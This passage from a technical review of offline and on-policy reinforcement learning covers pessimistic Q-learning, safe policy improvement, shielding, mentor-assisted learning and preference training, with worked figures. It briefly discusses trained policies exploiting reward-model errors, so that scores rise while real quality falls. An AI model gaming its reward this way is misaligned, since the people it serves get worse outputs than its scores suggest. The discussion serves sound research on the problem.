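Operators who rule out clearly bad actions bring the minimum occupancy μ_min down to zero, which makes the sample size for ordinary Q-learning infinite. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning*, therefore subtract a penalty in each update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − bₙ]

Here V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value, and bₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the pair's count. Yan and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and start every entry at 0, so a pair that never occurs keeps the lowest possible score. In the robot's corridor, where starting values of 20 led to a fall, the equivalent would be to start every entry at the lowest value any policy could earn.

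To come within a small ε of the best policy's value, this method needs a number of transitions of the order of

S · C(π\*) / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

and a version with less noisy updates reduces the power of 1/(1 − γ) from five to three. The factor 1/μ_min is gone. Take 100 states and 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, and data in which half of the steps come from the best policy, so that its coefficient is at most 2. Apart from constants and logarithms, the first version needs 2 × 10⁹ transitions, or about six years of recording at ten per second. The second needs 2 × 10⁷, or about 23 days. Ordinary Q-learning needed about three million years when one pair had a probability of one in a billion. It promised more for that, since its guarantee covers every entry of the table, including values for actions that nobody wants to take.

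Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang apply pessimism to a problem closer to medicine, where each patient gets one treatment decision and the goal is to choose the best rule from a fixed class of treatment rules. A common estimate of a rule's value uses the patients who received the treatment the rule would have chosen, and weights each outcome by one over the probability of that treatment. If a rule gives medicine B to patients over 60, and doctors gave it to them one time in a thousand, each such patient who received it has a weight of 1,000, so one lucky recovery can make the rule look excellent. Earlier methods required strict positivity, which limits these weights. *Policy learning "without" overlap* instead subtracts a penalty from each rule's estimate, with a large penalty for rules that rely on rare treatments. The regret then depends on the overlap for the best rule and on how rich the class of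 rules is.

This result also covers data from a process that changes over time. If a trial moves patients away from a treatment that seems less effective, the probability of that treatment can fall to zero at any rate, as long as the best treatment for each kind of patient keeps a probability above some fixed level. The proof requires known treatment probabilities, which are available to experimenters but usually missing from hospital archives.

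### Pairs, trajectories and feedback on whole trajectories

The multi-step results above measure coverage for each state-action pair. Some older methods need the data to cover whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder. Importance sampling, for example, evaluates a new policy by weighting each recorded trajectory. At each step, it divides the new policy's probability of the action taken by the data-collecting policy's probability, and the weight is the product of these ratios. If the ratio can reach 2 at each step, the weight can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, over 100 steps. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon".

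Their illustration resembles the previous section's coin-flip example, in which the new policy always takes the first action. Over 100 steps, a recording gets a weight above zero only if all 100 flips chose that action, so a thousand recordings will almost certainly include none. Yet those recordings contain about 50,000 observations of each action, which is plenty to estimate each action's reward. Importance sampling can't use these observations because it treats every history as distinct, but a method that treats the state as the same at every step can.

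Importance sampling remains useful when the new policy stays very close to the data. If the ratio is at most 1.01 per step, for example, the weight over 100 steps is at most about 2.7. It is also useful when part of the state is hidden, because it doesn't need the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next.

People often judge whole trajectories, for example by noting whether a task succeeded or which of two attempts was better. Such feedback could bring the exponential cost back even for methods that cover pairs. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that it doesn't when the goal is a sum of rewards over the steps. Their method looks for rewards for the single steps that add up to the observed totals, and trains a policy pessimistically at the same time. With n trajectories of H steps,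 its regret is of the order of

H² · √(C(π\*) / n)

assuming that the developer's models can represent the true rewards and values. Take 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 2, and a tolerated loss of 10 out of a possible 100. Apart from constants and logarithms, that requires two million trajectories. Ren and Xie also prove that the dependence on H is unavoidable, and that it is one factor of H worse than with a reward recorded at every step. Comparisons between two trajectories work about as well as numerical totals if they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

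The number of trajectories needed can again grow exponentially when a trajectory counts as good only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that any method may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H in this case, even if the data cover every pair that the best policy uses and each action has a fixed outcome. Suppose one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and the data come from coin flips. Only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the failures give almost no information about which step went wrong. With a sum of rewards, a trajectory with 12 right actions scores higher than one with 8, so every trajectory is informative. For cases between these extremes, Ren and Xie define two measures of how much information is lost when the steps combine into one outcome, and prove that the amount of data needed stays manageable when both are small.

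### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can produce good policies even from rewards that carry no information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on simulated robot tasks. They replaced the true rewards in the data with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a one-legged robot called the hopper must move forward fast without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the policy that had produced the data and a policy trained to imitate it, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards gave them a reason to.

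Li and colleagues' explanation is that pessimism creates an incentive to stay where there are data, which they call a survival instinct. In the robot's corridor, suppose the wrong reward is −1 for each step in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Stopping in cell 3 for good is then worth −10. If the unseen action of driving forward is scored −100, the robot still stops. The same holds for any reward between −1 and 1, because a policy that stays within the data is always worth at least −10.

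Staying within the data is safe in this case, but it may not be useful. If the recordings also show the robot waiting in cell 1, the wrong reward makes waiting there the better choice. Li and colleagues therefore add a second condition, positive data bias, which requires that among policies that stay within the data, those that score best on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. They prove that if this condition holds and the data cover the best policy, enough pessimism keeps both the regret and the probability of leaving the data small. For safety alone, it is enough that the data contain only safe states and that some policy can remain among them, whatever the rewards are.

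Positive bias is common because people stop recordings when something goes wrong. The simulator ends a hopper recording when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to be the best ones. The results followed this pattern:

| Data | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and walker data in which longer recordings scored much higher | Often good, sometimes better than with true rewards |
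| Hopper and walker data from a mixture of many policies | Generally worse than with true rewards |
| Half-cheetah data, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, apart from expert recordings | Mostly no better than imitation |
| Expert recordings of the walker and half-cheetah | Expert level with all five methods |

Robustness also depended on the method. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, were generally the most robust, while the popular method CQL failed almost completely on the walker data. On 15 tasks with a robot arm, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards mostly matched or beat imitation. This result is weaker than it sounds because imitation often beat offline reinforcement learning with the true reward on those tasks.

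One design choice qualifies the hopper and walker results. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that ended an episode. A fall therefore took the agent outside the data, where pessimism penalizes it, instead of to a recorded end of the episode. This selection gave the training data information about falling that the wrong rewards lacked. The separate safety test explicitly used selection in the same way, deleting every transition with a safety cost and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The resulting policies performed about as well as the best specialized safety method for each task and generally had low costs, except on one group of tasks where the robot moves in circles. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

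These findings complicate the advice to collect data on everything. Broader data let a developer with the right reward train a better policy, but they also give a policy trained on a wrong reward more ways to go wrong. On half-cheetah data that mixed mediocre and expert recordings, performance got worse as the reward differed more from the true one. The results also make benchmark scores harder to interpret, since a policy can score well without learning anything from its reward. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a control.

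### Where the guarantee runs out

A pessimistic policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover, but that policy may be poor. If every answer in a chatbot's data names the wrong president, matching the best covered answer still means giving a wrong one. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no method can avoid this problem in general. When the best action is so rare that it is expected to appear only about once in N samples, every method has some loss in the worst case that doesn't shrink with N.

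The guarantee also fails if the penalty isn't valid. In the two-action example, a penalty of 0.3/√n gives B, the action seen once, a score of 0.70 and A a score of about 0.60, so the developer again chooses B. A penalty of 50/√n is valid but makes the guarantee for A uninformative: a loss of at most 1, which is true of any choice when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As the penalty grows, the rule ends up choosing the most frequent action regardless of its reward.

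A valid penalty is easy to find when there is a table of counts. For other models, Jin and colleagues leave the developer to prove that a penalty is valid, though they give a proof for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A penalty based on counts also accounts only for random error. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, 10,000 ratings give a penalty of 0.01 even though the average rating may be off by 0.3. Similarly, the theorem for many steps assumes that the data come from the environment where the policy will run.

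Even with a valid penalty, pessimism can't show that an unseen action is bad. At the fork where the operators always turned left, a pessimistic robot turns left too, even if the right-hand corridor is the shortcut. More recordings of left turns reduce only the penalty on turning left.

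## The case for trusted policies, human help and abstention where data is missing

At the fork, a pessimistic robot never turns right because it scores an action without data as if it were bad. Other researchers think that an agent shouldn't rely on any score when it has no data. An unseen transition may be irreversible. If the right-hand corridor ends at a staircase, for example, a single attempt could wreck the robot. On this view, the agent should copy a policy that people already trust, ask a person, or do nothing, rather than guess what an untried action does or try it to find out.

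### Copying a trusted policy

A developer who wants to improve an existing policy, the baseline, often has recordings of it at work. The developer can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from these recordings and find the best policy in the estimated environment. The result is reliable if every state-action pair occurs often enough in the recordings. But Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, note that at least one pair almost always never occurs, even in very small problems.

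*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a method that needs plenty of data only where the new policy departs from the baseline policy. The developer picks a threshold m, and any state-action pair seen fewer than m times keeps its baseline probability. In each state, the rest of the probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The developer then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the procedure until the policy stops changing.

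Here is one such step in a single state, with a threshold of 10:

| Action | Times seen | Estimated value | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 14 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The third action has the highest estimated value, but five observations are too few to act on, so its probability stays at 0.2. The second action gets the remaining 0.8. If the third action's estimated value were −9, its probability would still stay at 0.2, whereas a pessimistic method would probably drop the action.

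Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. The third action has an estimated value of −9, so its probability would fall to 0 and the second action's would rise to 1. The five bad results behind that estimate may be bad luck, and the proof of safety no longer holds for this variant. In their experiments, however, it was even safer than the original rule and performed better in most cases.

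### The guarantee and its threshold

Let π_b be the baseline and π̂ the new policy. J is a policy's value in the real environment, and Ĵ its value in the estimated one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) − J(π_b) ≥ [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_b)] − (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/m) · log(2SA · 2^S / δ))

where V is the largest possible size of a value, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The true gain is therefore at least the estimated gain minus an error term. The estimated gain is never negative, because the developer could always have kept the baseline.

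The developer chooses the count threshold m, whereas the minimum probability c and the minimum occupancy μ_min are properties of the data. Quadrupling m halves the error term, but it also puts more state-action pairs below the threshold, which leaves less room to improve on the baseline policy. If m is higher than every count, the result is the baseline policy itself.

The formula is a poor guide to choosing m in practice. In the robot's corridor, with four states (three cells and the foot of the stairs), three actions, values between −10 and 10, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, m has to be about 2.9 million to bring the error term down to 1. With m = 7, which is more typical of experiments, the error term is about 640, although no policy can be more than 20 worse than another. The case for a small m is therefore empirical. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 datasets for each environment and trained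 policies on each dataset. Their method did better than the alternatives on both the overall average and the average of the worst 1%.

"Safe" in this literature means that, with high probability, the new policy is no worse than the baseline, up to some tolerance. A safe policy can therefore still cause harm. If the operators drove the robot down the stairs in one run out of a thousand, a new policy that does the same meets the standard. A policy under which the robot falls twice as often can also meet it, if the policy earns enough extra reward elsewhere to make up for the falls. If driving forward from cell 3 is rare in the data, the copying rule makes the new policy do it occasionally too, as the operators did.

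### Softer limits and unknown baselines

A hard threshold of 10 treats a pair seen nine times like one that never occurred. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state a budget for change:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions a

where e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a pair seen n times. Suppose the errors of the three actions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.06. The developer can move 0.3 of probability from the first action to the second, at a cost of 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1 from the first to the third, at a cost of 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.5). Changes that involve the rare action are possible but expensive.

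Nadjahi and colleagues found this soft version both safer and better on average in experiments, but its theory is weaker. One theorem limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), provided that in every state the new choice of actions looks at least as good as the baseline's. The other theorem drops this condition, which they consider too conservative, but assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast along the baseline's path. The average error at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the error at the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

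That assumption can fail in simple cases. Suppose the data enter a state through only one state-action pair, and the baseline then picks among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Splitting the observations among the three actions makes the average error about 1.7 times as large, but the assumption allows a factor of only 1.11 when γ is 0.9. For a given V, the error term in this theorem also grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) rather than in proportion to it.

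Often nobody can write down the baseline, for example when the data come from doctors. Simão and colleagues estimate it from how often each action occurs in each state. Any method with a guarantee relative to a known baseline then keeps it relative to the true one, with a slightly higher failure probability and an extra error of

(2R / (1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N))

where N is the number of trajectories, R the largest possible size of a reward, and 2δ′ the added failure probability. With 10,000 trajectories from the corridor, rewards between −1 and 1, and δ′ = 5%, this adds about 1. A hundred times as many trajectories would reduce it to 0.1.

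The estimate is least useful in states that never occur in the data, which is where copying matters most. It gives every action the same probability in those states, so a robot that copies it will move at random in an unfamiliar corridor, even though the operators might have known how to handle the corridor.

### A second guarantee from shielding

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a guarantee about harm itself. A shield is a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Earlier shields needed a trustworthy model of everything relevant to safety, whereas this one is built from a fixed dataset. The developer must still specify which states are unsafe, which states the agent should reach, and which transitions are possible, so only the transition probabilities may be unknown. At the fork, the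 developer would already have to know that the right-hand corridor can lead to a staircase.

For each possible transition, the developer computes an interval around its estimated probability, with a half-width of √(log(2/δ′)/(2n)) for a state-action pair seen n times. The developer then calculates, for each action, the chance of reaching a target state before any unsafe one, using the worst probabilities the intervals allow and assuming the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield permits the action only if this chance is above 1 − θ. The developer spreads any probability the baseline gave to blocked actions evenly over the permitted ones, then runs baseline bootstrapping with only the permitted actions.

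Suppose an action can lead either to the target or down the stairs, and no recording of it shows a fall. With θ = 0.2 and δ′ = 0.001, the shield blocks this action until the data contain about 95 observations of it. With θ = 0.01, about 38,000 observations are needed. These figures leave out a small adjustment that Galesloot and colleagues make to the observed frequencies. Like pessimism, the shield disfavors actions for which data are missing, but it does so by calculating the probability of harm instead of the reward.

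So, with high probability, the agent can still keep its chance of failure at or below θ after any permitted action. The risk over a whole run can still exceed θ, because the calculation assumes the safest behaviour from then on and, to stay tractable, ignores risks already taken. If an action carries a 10% risk of a fall and otherwise leaves the agent in a safe position, a shield with θ = 0.2 can permit it repeatedly. The chance of a fall within ten attempts would be about 65%.

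Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With small datasets, the shielded methods consistently earned more reward than the same methods without a shield. The difference mostly disappeared with large datasets. It was greatest in a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In a task where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

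Some of this advantage must come from the extra information, since the unshielded methods didn't know which states were unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues also infer safety only indirectly, from average rewards. A negative average means that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may still reach one. On the randomly generated environments, even the shielded policies' average rewards started slightly below zero. A fixed θ is also a problem, because the shield permits more actions as more data narrow the intervals. In some tasks, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew.

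### When there are too many states to count

All these guarantees depend on counting visits to each state-action pair. A robot with a camera practically never receives the same image twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1, and with any threshold above 1 the method returns the baseline unchanged. The required threshold also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because of the term 2^S inside the logarithm. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it is about 226 million observations per pair, compared with 2.9 million for the corridor. Laroche and colleagues applied their method to a navigation task by training a neural network and estimating the counts, but their theorems cover only finite problems.

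In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) consider baseline bootstrapping impractical at large scale and replace the counts with a world model, which predicts rewards and next states from a compressed description of the current state. They measure the model's average prediction error on data from the current policy. As with reward models, a low average can hide a large error in a region that this policy rarely visits, and the policy with the highest predicted return may lead straight to that region.

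Their remedy is to limit each update. For every action, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, with C below 1/γ. If γ is 0.9 and C is 1.1, an action with probability 0.2 stays between 0.18 and 0.22, and an action with probability zero stays at zero. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the true gain from such an update is at least the gain in the model minus an error term. That term is proportional to the average prediction errors and contains the factor

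1 / (1/D − γ)

where D is the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. For γ = 0.9, the factor is about 19 when D is 1.05 and 110 when D is 1.1. A limit on how far the policy moves thus does the work of a minimum count, much as a finite concentrability coefficient did in earlier bounds.

On 57 Atari games, this approach scored higher overall than PPO, a standard training method, and higher than PPO with a similar world model but no limit on its effects. However, the program discourages large ratios instead of forbidding them, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A version that trained the policy on trajectories generated by the world model had a lower median score than the standard methods. This result gives only weak support for the theorem's main use, justifying policy improvement inside the model.

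The main theorems also concern an agent that collects new data after each update, rather than one that learns from a fixed dataset, and they assume that the environment eventually resets. That assumption holds for an Atari game, which restarts after a loss, but not for a robot that can wreck itself.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Most theory about learning by trial and error rules out permanent damage in some way. It may assume that someone resets the agent from time to time, or that every state can be reached from every other. Some definitions of regret ignore permanent damage because they compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. Under such a definition, a robot that has broken itself by falling down the stairs counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

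*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. As at the fork, no rule can guarantee a good choice. Q-learning needs repeated visits to every state-action pair, but here a single visit to the wrong pair leaves the agent with low reward forever.

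Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, argue that an agent in an unknown environment will inevitably make some catastrophic mistakes, and that the aim should be never to repeat one. Their agents record each catastrophic state-action pair in a shared table, so that after one agent makes a mistake, none of them makes it again. In a small simulated world, this led to fewer catastrophic actions and higher rewards than ordinary PPO and several safe-learning methods.

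The table has to contain the action that caused the accident, which may have come many steps before the damage. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action this was. They also point out that a table fails in continuous environments, where the same state practically never recurs. The approach is practical only for a fleet that can tolerate losing one robot for each kind of mistake.

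### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it if it can ask someone who already knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes these probabilities. It should do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a smaller and smaller fraction of steps.

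This requires some way of applying old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one situation is about as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's action for that situation. Formally, if the agent uses the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

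Even with this assumption, the problem can't be solved in general. If the agent asks for help in a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. An average mistake carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 495,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

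The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn from feedback if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts the mentor's action and checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar situation before. If so, it acts on the prediction, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. Learnability limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps grows, both the gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's and the fraction of steps in which the agent asks go to zero.

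Avoiding catastrophe is not enough for a robot that also has deliveries to make. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to ordinary rewards in environments with irreversible transitions. Regret now means the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each lives with the consequences of its own actions. It splits into two parts:

- the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached
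- the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor in the states that the agent does reach

The similarity check makes the second part small. For the first part, the proof counts as a catastrophe any transition away from the states where the mentor would have ended up. The earlier guarantee covers this definition because it holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization.

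Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the regret per step and the fraction of steps with a question both go to zero. How fast this happens depends heavily on n:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
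|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures set the constants to 1. For a camera image, the mentor would in effect have to supervise forever. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it assumes a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They suggest the agent could start with an existing dataset, so its questions would not have to cover the whole range of situations. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, just as safe policy improvement is relative to the baseline, so an agent that learns from a reckless mentor can be just as reckless.

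### Doing nothing

A mentor may not be available, especially if there are many agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that can only abstain or commit. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to do well on one familiar input. Its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows with distance from the familiar input.

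Liaw and Plaut first show that ordinary exploration can be disastrous. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, then for some reward functions, an agent that commits on its first step whatever the input has infinite expected regret from that step alone.

Caution can't help if every input is far from the data. Suppose L is 1 and the agent runs for 1,000 steps, with every input at a distance of 1,000. If the existing policy would earn 1 on each input, an agent that always abstains loses 1,000 in total. If it would earn −999, committing even once loses 999. The agent can find out which is true only by committing. Liaw and Plaut prove that when the distance grows with the number of steps in this way, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per step goes to zero. The argument is similar to the one about the fork, except that here a single experiment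 can lose about as much as never experimenting.

Learning is possible when the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on every input further away than ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. It divides the nearer inputs into small cubes and commits in each cube until committing there proves harmful. It still learns by trial and error for these nearer inputs, which is tolerable because the limit on distance also limits the loss. The average regret per step goes to zero, but slowly if distant inputs are common. If the share of inputs beyond distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million inputs and never learns whether it should have committed on them.

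The result doesn't cover permanent damage in the strict sense. Any single loss is finite, so a long enough run can make up for it, and Liaw and Plaut leave inescapable states to future work. Their agent must also know L in advance, and abstaining must always be safe. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation may harm the patient.

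## The case for collecting data from the policy being trained

An agent that abstains or copies a baseline policy leaves gaps in its data unfilled, but a developer who can still collect data may be able to fill them. On-policy data come from the current version of the policy being trained, so each round of training changes the data collected for the next. Coverage therefore changes during training instead of being fixed by one dataset. This approach suits chatbots better than robots, which can damage themselves while collecting data.

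### New responses and new labels

In "on-policy training", the policy writes new responses and an existing reward model scores them. The term also covers training in which people, or another trusted judge, label the new responses as well. Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually don't have the new responses labeled. They collect comparisons between responses from the starting model, fit a reward model once, and use it for the rest of training.

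Only new labels add information about the true reward. The reward model that gave an invented life story a 2 when its true reward was −1 will keep overrating such stories, no matter how many the policy writes. A rater who compared a few of them with the correct answer would expose the error.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual result: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see stagnates or falls. For developers who can't afford new labels, they propose reweighting the old comparisons to resemble those that the current policy would produce. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and π the current one, a comparison between y and y′ gets the weight

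w = π(y | x) · π(y′ | x) / (π₁(y | x) · π₁(y′ | x))

Suppose the starting model gave correct, outdated and invented answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training has changed these to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. A comparison between a correct and an outdated answer then gets a weight of about 0.25, and one between a correct and an invented answer gets a weight of about 29. Refitting the reward model with these weights makes it more accurate on the answers that the policy now gives. The reweighting helps if the reward model is too simple to fit human judgments everywhere. If it could fit them exactly, the weights would make no difference with unlimited data.

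Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it only at intervals. This required no new labels, and on a summarization task and a chatbot task, the resulting policies beat those from both standard training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The weights require π₁ to give a positive probability to everything that π might write. Language models satisfy this formally, since they give every sequence of tokens some probability, but the weights can still be enormous. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest weight W, and one of its terms is

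W · L · √(2 log(2/δ) / N)

where L is the largest possible loss on one comparison, N the number of comparisons and δ the failure probability. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 5%, this is 0.027L if every weight is 1. But a comparison between two invented answers has a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, which raises the term to 43L and makes the bound useless. The dataset would contain about one such comparison, and it would count as much as 1,600 ordinary ones. Taking the square root of every weight brings 1,600 down to 40, at the price of some bias. If the data contain no invented answers at all, there is nothing to reweight.

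### How each batch can improve the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical argument for new labels. They study DPO in rounds. In each round the current policy writes two responses to every prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the developer fits the next policy to these comparisons. The target is the policy with the highest reward after a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π₀:

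π\*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The policy that generates the answers affects how often any two of them are compared. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer 99% of the time and ten other answers 0.1% of the time each. About 98% of its pairs contain the common answer twice and are uninformative, and two particular rare answers are almost never compared. If training on a first batch of labels produces a policy that gives all eleven answers equally often, those two rare answers make up 1.7% of pairs, about 8,000 times as many as before.

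The theorem makes this precise for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features of the response. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's. Let C(r) be a coverage factor, which measures how much more the target's responses can vary in some feature than those of a policy at distance r or less. The factor is 1 at distance zero and at most e^(2r). After a round with n comparisons, the new distance satisfies

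(new r)² ≤ A · C(r) / n

with high probability, where A collects the remaining factors. A smaller distance means better coverage, which in turn means a smaller distance after the next round. The table assumes a starting distance of R = 5, the worst case C(r) = e^(2r), A = R² = 25 and 100,000 comparisons per round. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
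|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 109 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.016 |

A fifth round would change almost nothing, because coverage is nearly perfect by then and the remaining error comes from label noise, which only larger batches can reduce.

A developer with a fixed dataset has to live with the first row. Kim and colleagues prove that to get within a distance ε, any method that uses only comparisons from the reference policy needs in the worst case a number of the order of

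C(R) / ε²

whereas on-policy DPO needs the larger of

R² / ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε).

The number of on-policy comparisons needed still contains 1/ε², but the coverage factor no longer multiplies it. In the example, reaching a distance of 0.016 takes about 86 million comparisons from the reference policy, or 400,000 on-policy comparisons collected in four batches.

The result needs strong assumptions. The judge's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, and the rewards must be linear in the known features. The target's responses must vary in every feature, and the coverage factor must grow regularly with distance. Each batch must contain at least C(R) comparisons, apart from other factors. If C(R) is a billion, the first batch needs about a billion comparisons, as it would with offline data. With on-policy sampling, the developer doesn't need another billion comparisons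 for each further gain in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also describe a method in which the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage. Half of each batch comes from a distribution that the developer designs before training, so that the comparisons are informative about every feature. This is close to guaranteeing positivity by design, and two rounds are then enough. But the developer must know the features of every possible response and get labels for responses that the model might almost never write.

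### Experiments with a fixed judge

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries and on general chat. In both cases an existing reward model picked the better response.

The summarization experiment compared a small language model trained on-policy for five rounds with an offline model that made five passes over the first round's data. GPT-5 mini judged the results, which were averaged over five runs. The on-policy model gained clearly more in both win rate and reward score, while the offline model levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The on-policy model also learned from five times as many labelled pairs, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its source.

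The chat experiments started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.0%. Three passes over fixed data raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three.

The new data in these experiments gives the policy more information about the reward model, but gives the reward model no new information about human preferences. Another theorem in the same paper shows that if a policy learns directly from a reward model's scores instead of from noisy choices, its error can fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the guaranteed bound never falls below the reward model's own error. Language models other than the reward model judged the results, so the reward models were apparently good enough for three to five rounds. This is weak evidence about longer training, which gives a policy more time to find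 the reward models' mistakes.

### How training can lose the best response

On-policy training can also make coverage worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and many of its successors. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best response. In their example, the policy starts with good coverage, needing six samples on average.

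The example has one prompt. Its numbers depend on the regret ε that the developer is willing to accept, and for ε = 0.0001 they are:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 0.9997 | 1/3 |
| 10,000 others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

A softmax policy keeps one number, or logit, for each response and gives higher probabilities to responses with higher logits. Without a KL penalty, REINFORCE changes the logit of response y in each step by

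α · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

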